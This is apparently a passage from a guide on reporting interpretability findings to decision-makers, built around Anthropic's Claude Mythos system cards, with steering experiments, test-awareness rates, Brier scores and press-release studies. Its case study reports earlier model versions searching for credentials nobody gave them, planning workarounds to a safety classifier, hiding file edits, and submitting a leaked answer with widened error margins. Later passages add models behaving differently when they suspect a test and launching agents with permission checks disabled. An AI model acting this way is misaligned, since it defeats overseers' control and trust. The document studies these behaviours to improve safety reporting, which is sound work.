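The *Likelihood* field contains a falsifiable statement, followed by a term from ICD 203 and its percentage range. Without this field, readers guess the odds themselves. It also makes it harder for the writer to avoid a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong, which ODNI tells analysts not to do. Laboratories already use estimative words in this way. In its August risk report, Anthropic calls unknown severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and uses "somewhat unlikely" in two of the supporting claims. "Somewhat unlikely" appears on none of the official scales compared earlier, so a label would need to give percentages beside it.

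The *Confidence* field gives a rating of low, moderate or high and the main reason for it. Keeping this field separate from likelihood satisfies the American rule against combining the two in a sentence. The reason matters more than the rating, because a leader who reads "low, because we tested one transcript" knows what she could pay to fix.

The *best rival explanation* is the most plausible other account of the same result, together with any evidence against it. One is enough, because a list of five will probably include some weak ones, and readers may then assume the strong one is weak too.

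The last field, *what would change the judgment*, names a test and the results that would raise or lower confidence. It helps a leader decide whether to wait, and it prevents a team from dismissing a disappointing result after the fact. Outside readers notice when a laboratory leaves this out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its latest model fell short of a threshold for biological risk, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it.

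### One grade or eight fields

Eight fields are a lot to read, and a single grade would be easier to remember. Astronomers have a well-known proposal of that kind for possible signs of alien life. In 2021 James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and his colleagues proposed the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale, which has seven levels:

1. Researchers detect a signal that life could produce.
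2. They rule out contamination.
3. They show that life could produce the signal in that particular environment.
4. They show that every known non-biological source is implausible there.
5. They find a second, independent sign of life.
6. New observations rule out other explanations that people proposed after the announcement.
7. Follow-up observations find behaviour that researchers had predicted life there would show.

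A newspaper can print "level 2 of 7" in a headline, and readers will see that the astronomers have much more work to do. A research team can also use the scale to decide what to do next. Several of its levels closely resemble the checks described earlier. Ruling out contamination is like comparing a model with an untrained copy, and the fifth level requires a second, independent method.

The scale works for astronomers because every claim it grades concerns the same question, whether there is life, and the steps come in a fairly natural order. Interpretability findings concern many different questions. One team might have a probe for sabotage that works on fresh prompts and on the released model, but never have run an intervention. Another might have reduced sabotage by steering, but only on a single transcript from an early version. If the scale ranked interventions above replication, the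 steering result would get the higher grade, even though the probe would be the better monitor. Reversing the order would mislead a leader who wanted to know which result might lead to a way of changing the model.

Anthropic's November 1-to-10 scale for internal readings has a similar weakness. According to the passage cheema quotes from the card, a score of 2 to 5 means either that the evidence for an internal state is weak or that the state is present but unconnected to the model's behavior. A model that plainly recognized a test and behaved as usual could therefore score the same as one that showed only a faint hint of recognition, even though the first result would be reassuring and the second would call for more work.

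For these reasons, the label should keep its separate fields. A single grade still makes sense for sorting hundreds of findings when someone will read the full label before acting. If there is room for only two fields, the writer should keep the finding and the confidence rating with its reason. Nobody seems to have compared a single grade with separate fields on readers of system cards, and Duke's experiments suggest that some readers may not know how to use a confidence rating.

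### When Mythos Preview overstepped its permissions

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains a good case for trying out the label. Anthropic's staff saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In some, the model exceeded its permissions to finish a task. Researchers examined its activations in several of these sessions, using sparse autoencoder features, activation verbalizers and directions representing emotions or character traits.

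In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The model reported that it lacked signing credentials, and the user replied that it had managed this before. The model then searched for credentials that nobody had given it. Anthropic found that a feature for security risks and data leaks became active as the search began and grew stronger as it went further. An "unsafe and risky code" feature was active intermittently and peaked when the model suggested its most intrusive step.

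In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned a workaround that would let the user add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text it was writing mentioned none of these. The classifier blocked the workaround too, and the model wrote a clean script.

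The other two sessions involved cover-ups. In one, the model gave itself privileges to edit files it had no permission to change, and arranged for the evidence to disappear afterwards. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to its task in records it had been told not to read. It submitted that answer without disclosing this, and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspiciously precise.

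Features with names like "unsafe and risky code" activate during these acts, and in the session with the missing credentials, the feature's activation even peaked as the behaviour got worse. Readers will naturally think the features caused the acts. If that were true, engineers could make the model safer by turning the feature down.

But such features are also active for harmless reasons. When Anthropic used them to monitor training, it flagged transcripts in which their activity was higher than in 99 per cent of a comparison set, then discarded groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. A researcher who looks through enough features after an incident will probably find an alarming one by chance, as in the scan of the dead salmon, so she has to change the feature to learn what it does.

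### What steering did

Anthropic researchers ran that experiment on the session with the missing credentials. They steered the model towards or away from the "unsafe and risky code" feature at various strengths, had it continue the session many times, and measured how often it kept searching for credentials and how often it refused.

Steering strongly towards the feature reduced the model's search for credentials, the opposite of what the tempting reading predicts. The model often stopped, called the task unsafe and declined to go on. Steering away from the feature also reduced the search, but in this case the model didn't consider looking for credentials and tried to do the job by ordinary means.

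Both results make sense if the feature affects two steps:

P(searches) = P(considers searching) × P(goes ahead | considers searching)

The numbers below are invented, but they show how this could work.

| Steering | Considers searching | Goes ahead if it does | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly away from the feature | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| None | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Slightly towards it | 95% | 85% | 81% |
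| Strongly towards it | 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the credentials session, even moderate steering towards the feature reduced the search, so the rise in the third row did not appear there. But Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that in some other settings moderate steering made the misbehaviour more common, while stronger steering led mostly to refusals.

Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and something like disapproval of it. On this account, increasing the feature slightly makes the action more salient to the model, but increasing it a lot triggers refusal. To support this, the researchers compared the feature's direction with their directions for emotions. The ten closest emotions were all negative and agitated, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

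The resemblance is slight, however. The cosine similarity for those three was 0.13, where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 means that they are at right angles. This is still well above chance, since two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically score about 0.01 or -0.01. But directions for hatred, disgust and rage probably resemble one another too, so ten matches are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be. The refusals are better evidence for the explanation.

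An engineer who had only suppressed the feature would have reported that it promotes the behaviour, and one who had only amplified it would have reported that it inhibits the behaviour. Either might then have recommended the wrong fix. Suppressing the feature did reduce the search in this session, so the feature plays some part. But suppressing it in a released model might also weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous work, and nobody has ruled that out.

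In the same card, the directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" are better candidates for something that encourages reckless acts, though a reviewer looking for a "danger" feature would be unlikely to check them. Anthropic took real sessions in which an earlier version had done something destructive without permission, cut them off just before the act, and had the model continue. Steering towards these directions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. Without steering, the positive emotion directions were also more active before destructive acts than before harmless pauses to think. The observation and the intervention therefore agree, unlike with the "unsafe and risky code" feature.

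The training data may explain some of the behaviour more simply. When the researchers searched it for key phrases and commands from the incidents, they sometimes found examples that had rewarded closely related behaviour. They had much less success tracing the effects of later training to particular features, partly because a feature's influence on behaviour often changed during that training. For the same reason, the steering result may not hold for the final version of the model.

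### Awareness, episode by episode

The card's introductory sections contain two summary statements about what the model knew. One covers three episodes in which earlier versions tried to hide something, and concludes from the readings that those versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". The other, in a list of key findings, covers unwanted behaviour in general and states that the model "often recognizes transgressive actions as such while taking them". The table compares both statements with the more detailed account later in the card.

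| Episode | Summary statement that covers it | Account in the body of the card |
|---|---|---|
| Missing credentials | "often recognizes transgressive actions as such" | Some awareness that the actions might be unsafe or cross boundaries, but no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong |
| Blocked setting | "aware their actions were deceptive" | Features tracked that the model was getting round a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong" |
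| Hidden file change | "aware their actions were deceptive" | Features for malware, manipulation and concealment were active, and the verbalizer described a cleanup to avoid detection |
| Leaked answer | "aware their actions were deceptive" | Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active, and the verbalizer and the model's written reasoning agreed |

The gap is widest for the blocked setting. The activation verbalizer described the model as regarding its workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic accepted that interpretation in the body of the card. There, Anthropic also treats this episode as an overly aggressive action and examines only the other two as cover-ups, although the introduction groups all three together. For the missing credentials, the body supports "unsafe", which is weaker than "transgressive" because an engineer can know a step is risky and still believe she is allowed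 to take it.

The evidence for the two cover-ups is much better. In the leaked-answer case, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that accidentally exposed the answer, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. This change makes it less likely that the features were active throughout for some unrelated reason. The model also wrote that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a reader could suspect concealment without any interpretability evidence.

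The readings add more in the case of the hidden file change, but they also have less support from the model's own text. The model left a comment saying it was removing its changes to keep later comparisons of the files clean, which Anthropic concedes is a plausible justification. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at that point, and the verbalizer described an attempt to avoid detection. A sceptic could say that both tools were responding to code that resembled malware and to the model's earlier description of its plan as "sneaky". Moderate confidence seems fair for the claim that the model represented its cleanup as concealment in this session. The card reports no steering experiment on these representations, so neither episode shows that they caused the concealment.

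Even the introduction's summary of the model's behaviour differs from the body. In the introduction, Anthropic says the model accidentally obtained an exact answer and then tried to solve the question independently. In the body, in what appears to be the same episode, the model submits the leaked value. The second version is more damaging, and someone who reads only the introduction wouldn't see it.

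Anthropic warned that verbalizers may invent details and that results from various early versions may not represent the final one. It wrote "we speculate" when it suggested that the drive to complete the task had outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. It also reported no clear cover-ups by the final version and, in its automated monitoring, a rate below one in a million coding transcripts for earlier versions. But in its key finding about recognizing transgressive actions, Anthropic referred only to "the model" and didn't mention that these analyses used earlier versions. It explained in a footnote that "reckless" was shorthand and generally implied nothing about the model's internal reasoning, and a similar note would have helped for "aware".

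### Three ways to write the finding

An overclaim about the steering result might read:

> An internal "unsafe code" feature drives Claude Mythos to break rules, and the model knows it is breaking them.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, from April 2026, came close to the second half of this, since its headline continues "and tries to hide it". The headline is too short to mention the earlier versions or how rare the cover-ups were. A leader who believed the first half might order engineers to suppress the feature without asking what else it does.

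A cautious writer might put it like this:

> Interpretability analysis suggests that the model may have some internal awareness of unsafe actions, but the methods have limitations and the results are tentative.

Every part of that sentence is defensible, but the sentence is nearly useless. It would fit almost any finding about a model's misbehaviour, and it leaves out the surprising result, that amplifying the feature reduced the behaviour. A leader can't tell from it whether to act, so she will probably do nothing.

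The full label takes more space. Anthropic did not estimate a likelihood, so the odds below are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of result | Effect of an intervention (steering) |
| Finding | Steering an early version of Claude Mythos Preview strongly towards its "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced how often it searched for credentials that nobody had given it, and steering away from the feature also reduced this. |
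| Not shown | That the feature drives rule-breaking, that the model knew it was breaking a rule, or that changing the feature would make the released model safer. |
| Model and conditions | An early version; one coding session, continued many times. |
| Likelihood | On ten new sessions with the same version, steering strongly towards the feature is likely (55–80 per cent) to reduce overstepping by at least a quarter in six or more. There is a 20 to 45 per cent chance that it will not. The same effect is possible in the released version, but Anthropic reported no test of it. |
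| Confidence | Low, because Anthropic gave detailed results for only one session and reported no comparison with random steering of the same strength. |
| Best rival explanation | Any push this strong makes the model more likely to stop. Its output stayed coherent and its refusals called the task unsafe, which counts against this. |
| What would change the judgment | If random steering reduced the search as much, the finding would tell us little about this feature. If it did not, and the effect held in new sessions and with a direction found by another method, confidence would rise to moderate. |

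The rating is low, even though the experiment tested both directions, because a finding gets the lowest rating it earns on any check. Anthropic may have tried random directions and left them out of the card. If so, a sentence reporting the result would answer the main objection. "Likely" and "low" are compatible here because Anthropic describes suppression at high strength as a recurring pattern but details only one example.

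The awareness finding needs its own label, because it concerns an association and has different evidence behind it. Its finding field could replace the statement in the card's introduction:

> In two sessions, features named for concealment or avoiding suspicion were active while earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview hid a forbidden step. In two other sessions, features named for unsafe or forbidden actions were active, but the readings gave no clear evidence that the model regarded its actions as wrong.

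This breaks the rule of one sentence per finding, and strictly the two groups of sessions should have separate labels. But in a summary it seems better to keep them together, because a reader who saw only the first sentence would be misled about how often the evidence points to concealment.

### The cards that followed

In the summary of the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model "is aware" of its transgressions, a stronger claim than it made in the body of the April card. The June claim was based on new analyses of a different model, so the stronger wording may reflect stronger evidence. But readers can't tell that from the summary, and a line giving the type of result would have helped them.

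In the September executive summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model's rule-breaking behavior and made no interpretability claim about it. Monitoring had caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized, and very rarely launching other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. Anthropic also reported that the model was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected, and called this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". Unlike the June sentence on awareness, that phrase gives the strength of the evidence as well as the conclusion. The analyses of model internals took up only about four pages, compared with about 32 in April, so there was also less to summarize.

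Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a label for a finding about the model's internals should name both. Their shared card again has a separate section on model internals. Mowshowitz lists it under the same number as in September.

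The November card explains what its scores for internal states mean, which is better than leaving "aware" undefined. But cheema quotes a definition of evaluation awareness in which the model "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". Without an intervention showing that awareness affected the choice, the finding field should say only that signs of test awareness "accompanied" it.

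## Briefing decision-makers and keeping a record

A label only helps if it is still attached when the finding reaches someone who has to act on it. Several people may rewrite the finding before then, including some who took no part in the research. For example, the test-awareness results for Claude Mythos Preview appeared in the body of a system card, its summary, a risk report and the press, and lost details along the way.

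### Three rates for test awareness

Anthropic wanted to know how often Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without saying so. Its automated audits put the model through invented situations, such as working as a shopping assistant for a criminal marketplace. After removing transcripts that openly mentioned testing, the researchers applied an activation verbalizer at the start of each of the model's replies and checked whether its description of the model's activations mentioned an evaluation. They also did this for ordinary coding work inside the company.

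| Setting | What the researchers counted | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Turns | 7.6 per cent, and another 9.4 per cent ambiguous |
| Audits | Conversation branches | About 29 per cent |
| Internal coding work | Turns | About 0.3 per cent |

All three figures are true because they count different things. A branch is a conversation that the model sees as separate from the others, and it counts as aware if even one of its turns shows signs. If each turn had an independent 7.6 per cent chance of showing them, the share of aware branches with *n* turns would be

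1 − (1 − 0.076)ⁿ

This gives 27 per cent for four turns and 33 per cent for five. Real branches may be longer, because the signs clustered in certain scenarios, such as those where the model faced shutdown. The match is also rough because the 7.6 per cent includes turns where the model mentioned the test in writing, while the 29 per cent covers only unspoken awareness.

The 0.3 per cent comes from 465 transcripts of real work, in which seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs. A comparison between tests and real work has to use the same unit for both. The signs were nearly 30 times as common in tests when counted by turn, and at least 19 times as common when counted by conversation, since seven turns can fall in at most seven of the 465 transcripts, or 1.5 per cent. Comparing the 29 per cent of test conversations with the 0.3 per cent of real turns would mix the units and give a ratio of about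 100. Some of the difference may come from the subject matter, because the audits were full of ethical dilemmas and the internal work was coding. Anthropic warns that false signs could be more common in real work with higher stakes.

Anthropic also built a probe for test awareness, using pairs of prompts that did or did not present a situation as a test. It found the probe "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic was more confident when both methods flagged the same transcript, and it published four examples from the top 5 per cent of probe readings. But even if the probe were useless, about one in twenty of the transcripts the verbalizer flagged would land there by chance, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it looked through. The exact rates therefore deserve low confidence. The claim that the signs are more common in these tests than in internal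 coding deserves more, because a verbalizer that mentioned evaluations at random would do so about equally often in both.

Each rate is useful for a different decision. An evaluator deciding how many test conversations to treat with caution should use the 29 per cent, because one moment of suspicion could affect everything the model does afterwards. Someone designing more realistic tests needs the rate by turn, broken down by scenario, to see what makes the model suspicious. A leader who wants to use monitored internal work as a check on the tests needs the 0.3 per cent, which suggests that the model rarely mistakes such work for a test. None of the three rates shows whether suspicion changed the model's behaviour, which is what a leader deciding on a release most needs to know.

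### What dropped out on the way

| Document | Wording | What dropped out | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the system card | "about 29% of transcripts" | The unit: the body gives this rate for branches | The researcher who did the counting |
| Risk report | Suppressing test awareness "led to modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" | The model version: the experiment used an earlier one | A colleague who compares the text with the label |
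| News article | "7.6% of interactions" | The unit: the rate is for turns | The laboratory's press officer |

In the body of the card, Anthropic reports that most full transcripts contained some unspoken awareness, perhaps partly because some investigations ended with a "debrief" that discussed testing openly. But a reader of the summary would think that 71 per cent of transcripts contained no unspoken awareness. The researcher who counted them would probably have noticed the discrepancy at once, so any summary sentence that reports her result should require her approval.

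The risk report is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the card. It quotes the card's account of the steering experiment word for word but leaves out the preceding sentence, which specifies that the experiment used "a previous version of the model". Later in the update, Anthropic writes that this steering "did not show an increase in risk-relevant behavior", although the card reported slightly higher scores for deception. Anthropic may have meant only behaviour related to the risks covered in the update, but a reader can't tell. To catch the missing version, someone would have had to compare the passage with a label that had a field for the model version, because the quotation itself matches the card.

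TechRadar's article *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* correctly quotes an Anthropic researcher on "7.6% of turns", but its summary calls them interactions. Anyone who takes an interaction to be a conversation will think the rate is about a quarter of what Anthropic found. A press officer can reduce such mistakes by giving journalists one sentence that includes the unit, and by asking for a correction when an article gets it wrong.

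Leaving out the number doesn't solve the problem. In the June summary for Mythos 5, Anthropic called rates of test awareness "significant", which could mean large, important or statistically distinguishable from zero.

The person who writes the briefing also has to explain what the finding means for the reader's decision, which the label leaves out. Given the same label, a regulator may need to know whether a company has met a legal duty, while a head of research has to decide what to test next.

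### Exaggeration in press releases

Much of the exaggeration in health news begins in the press release, though people often blame journalists for it. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles they described and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

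| Type of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it when the release did | News stories containing it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell research applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The exaggeration didn't clearly increase coverage. Of the releases that overstated a cause, 57 per cent led to at least one story, compared with 50 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

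These results are correlations, and journalists may exaggerate the same topics as press officers without being influenced by the press release. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomized trial with nine British press offices and 312 press releases (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). For some releases, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For others, they suggested adding a statement about whether the study could establish a cause. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got only a trivial one, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

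The randomized comparison found only small differences. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of news stories when the researchers had set out to correct the release's wording and in 52 per cent when they hadn't. The corrections had no clear effect on the main claims in the text. Many releases in the control group were already careful, and the press offices rejected many of the suggested changes, so the releases in the two groups ended up similar.

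Adams and colleagues then compared releases by their final wording, whichever group they had been in. News headlines matched the evidence 60 per cent of the time when the release's headline did and 32 per cent when it didn't. This comparison was not randomized, as they acknowledge, but journalists write from press releases, so a causal link is plausible. Careful wording didn't measurably reduce coverage in either analysis.

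Press offices also seem able to change their habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report such an improvement in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, though the timing alone can't show that the research caused it.

The most useful result for an AI laboratory is that news stories usually left out a release's caveats. When a release included an explicit statement about cause, only 20 per cent of stories included one. When the release's main claim matched the evidence, 67 per cent of stories had a main claim that did. A laboratory should therefore put the most important limit in the sentence that states the finding, rather than rely on a caveat further down.

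It should also check the original paper. Sumner and colleagues used the journal article as their standard, so they didn't count exaggeration that began there. The audit of interpretability papers described earlier suggests that this approach would miss a lot, since about half of the claims examined were too strong for their methods.

### How a finding should enter a decision

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. A leader who understands the claim this way will want to know whether the model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

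In the steering experiment on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers weakened directions associated with test awareness, monitoring and behaving differently when observed, and used random directions as a control. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately but stayed below the normal rate for Claude Opus 4.6. The largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Deception increased slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

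Given this result, a leader should trust the good scores on misuse somewhat less, and she has less reason to discount the scores on deception. How much the result matters depends on what she is deciding. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, which already limited misuse, so the result gave little reason to withhold the model from them. The result would matter much more in a decision about general release.

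A decision memo could record this in a few sentences. The following example is invented:

> We will give the model to selected partners. We base this decision mainly on monitored internal use. Steering an early version to suppress its awareness of being tested made it somewhat more willing to help with misuse, so we are relying less on the misuse tests. Before any general release, we will repeat the experiment on the final version and delay the release if cooperation with misuse more than doubles.

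The memo makes clear which evidence the decision depends on and what result would change it. It also prevents people from using the finding to justify later decisions it can't support.

Other models may respond to tests differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the test was meant to measure did, in opposite directions depending on whether the information was right or wrong.

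By contrast, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when told it was being tested. On a task designed to tempt models to cheat, it took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice describes this as tentative work done in a couple of days. Still, a leader shouldn't assume that April's steering result applies to a model released in November.

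### What "further reassured" is worth

In the April update, Anthropic also writes that it is "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of interpretability work it has done on recent models. This comes at the end of an argument that Mythos Preview probably isn't hiding misaligned goals, because models up to Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to be hiding them and Mythos Preview came from a similar process. Anthropic gives this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability than previous releases.

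The sentence should therefore count for very little in a decision about Mythos Preview. It mostly concerns other models, and it cites the system cards without naming a method or a result. Anthropic's word "limited" is a fair warning. The steering experiment matters more in the update, where Anthropic uses it, together with monitored internal use, to argue that test awareness probably doesn't undermine its assessment. But Anthropic admits that it has no direct evidence that such steering would reliably reveal hidden misalignment, and it hadn't used steering in its most realistic tests.

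A leader who reads that her staff are reassured should ask how often the investigation would have found a problem if there had been one. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an investigation finds nothing. If the investigation detects hidden goals with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance is

0.05 × (1 − *d*) / [0.05 × (1 − *d*) + 0.95]

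Her estimate should fall to 0.5 per cent if the investigation catches 90 per cent of hidden goals, but only to 3.6 per cent if it catches 30 per cent. Her staff might feel equally reassured in both cases.

Anthropic has tested its auditing methods in four exercises on models it deliberately trained to misbehave. By its account, the audits succeeded in the earlier exercises but missed the misbehaviour in the latest one, where the model put bugs into code only after working across several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's separate monitoring caught the behaviour. The exercises tested auditing as a whole, so they don't give a detection rate for interpretability alone, and a leader should ask for one.

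She should also ask whether removing the sentence would change the overall rating. It probably wouldn't, because Anthropic bases its "moderate confidence" in the model's alignment mainly on other evidence.

### Questions for the reader

Someone who receives a finding without a label can still get most of the missing information by asking a few questions:

1. Did the researchers change something inside the model, or only observe it?
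2. Did they study the version I am deciding about?
3. If there is a percentage, what is it a percentage of?
4. If there had been a problem, how often would this method have found it?
5. What is the best other explanation for the result?
6. What would we do differently if the finding turned out to be wrong?
7. Could we learn anything before the deadline that would change your mind?

The sixth question is a good one to start with when time is short. If nobody would act differently, the leader doesn't need to settle how reliable the finding is. If the whole decision depends on it, she should ask the other six questions and probably call in someone from outside the team.

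### Whether stated uncertainty costs trust

A laboratory might fear that readers will trust it less if it admits how uncertain its findings are. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

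The table gives the pooled effects from all four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone.

| | Numeric range | Verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range made people trust the number slightly less but had no detectable effect on their trust in the people who produced it. The vague caveat lowered both kinds of trust more than the range did. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable if readers hadn't realized it was uncertain. Calling a figure "estimated" didn't lower trust, but it also didn't make people see the figure as more uncertain.

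van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Those who saw a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent around the figure of 3.9 found it slightly more uncertain, but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, got similar results with 10,519 people and statistics about COVID-19. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in its source.

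Average reactions to published ranges can hide the readers who react badly. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research on environmental risks, in which between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and between 8 and 20 per cent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A laboratory that publishes ranges should expect a few readers to think worse of it for doing so.

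The experiments support the label's use of numbers for likelihood better than its confidence rating. They tested margins around official statistics, and van der Bles and colleagues say more research is needed on how people react to statements about the quality of the evidence. Readers may also be more suspicious of a company reporting on its own product than of a statistics office. But the results give writers a good reason to replace vague caveats with figures where they can. For example, Anthropic could have written that between 7.6 and 17 per cent of turns showed signs of test awareness, depending on how many of the ambiguous turns were real cases, instead of warning that the rate was uncertain.

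### Asking readers to restate the finding

The simplest way to find out whether a briefing worked is to ask the reader to explain the finding without looking at the briefing. Doctors check patients' understanding in a similar way, called teach-back. The writer asks what the researchers found, why the model behaved as it did, and what the reader would do about it, then compares the answers with the label.

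Suppose a legislator's aide answers, "The model knew it was in a test 29 per cent of the time, so the tests are worthless." She has the number right, but "knew" is too strong for signs that a verbalizer picked up. "Of the time" is also wrong, because the figure is a share of conversation branches. And in concluding that the tests are worthless, she ignores the steering experiment, in which suppressing test awareness had only a moderate effect. The writer can quickly correct all three errors before she passes them on.

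Asking a reader what she would do about a finding is the best test of whether she understood it, because she can repeat a label word for word and still act on a misunderstanding. If she proposes to "switch off the deception feature", she has mistaken a finding about where deception is represented in the model for an explanation of what causes it.

A laboratory can also test a label on a few colleagues from other departments before publishing it. If a third of all readers would make a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of five colleagues makes it is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent. If only one makes the mistake, the writer can explain the point to her, but if three do, the label needs rewriting, probably starting with the "Not shown" field.

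### Keeping the record

A laboratory should also check whether its judgments were right. For each label, it can add a line to a shared file with the date, the checkable statement, its probability, the confidence rating and the person who will judge the outcome and record it. The Pentagon's experiment with percentages in the 1970s suffered partly because analysts tracked their results inconsistently, so one named person should be responsible for the file.

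The file should also record changes of method. Anthropic reported unspoken test awareness in about 29 per cent of branches for Mythos Preview in April, and cheema quotes rates of 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The April figure shouldn't be read as the start of a steady rise, because it counts branches in which a verbalizer found any sign of awareness, while the later figures count transcripts in which a judge connected the awareness to a choice the model made. When a risk rating changes, the file should record whether the danger or the evidence changed, as Anthropic did when it moved from "very low" to "low".

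Once enough results are in, the laboratory can score itself with the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. For *N* statements, with *p* for the probability given to each and *o* for the outcome (1 if the statement held and 0 if it didn't), the score is

Brier score = (1/*N*) × sum of (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

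In a hypothetical example, a team rates five statements at 90 per cent and three of them hold. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The team's score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50 per cent every time. Rating all five at 60 per cent would have scored (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 5 = 0.24.

The team could have improved its score further, to 0.02, by giving the three successful statements 90 per cent and the two failures 20 per cent instead of calling everything 60 per cent. A team improves its Brier score by telling strong findings from weak ones as well as by avoiding overconfidence. When a team has used a term such as "likely (55–80 per cent)", it can score the statement using the middle of the range, 67.5 per cent.

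Five statements are too few to judge a team by. Even if each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, three or fewer would hold about 8 per cent of the time. If only 30 out of 50 held, bad luck would not be a plausible explanation, unless the statements all depended on the same flawed tool. A team can also improve its score by choosing easy statements, so someone outside the team should help to pick them. Leaders should compare scores only between teams that predicted similar things.

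The team can also use the same file to check its confidence ratings. After each new test, it records how far its estimate moved. Estimates rated "high" should usually move less than those rated "low". If they don't, the team should find out which of its checks missed the problem before it rates another estimate "high".
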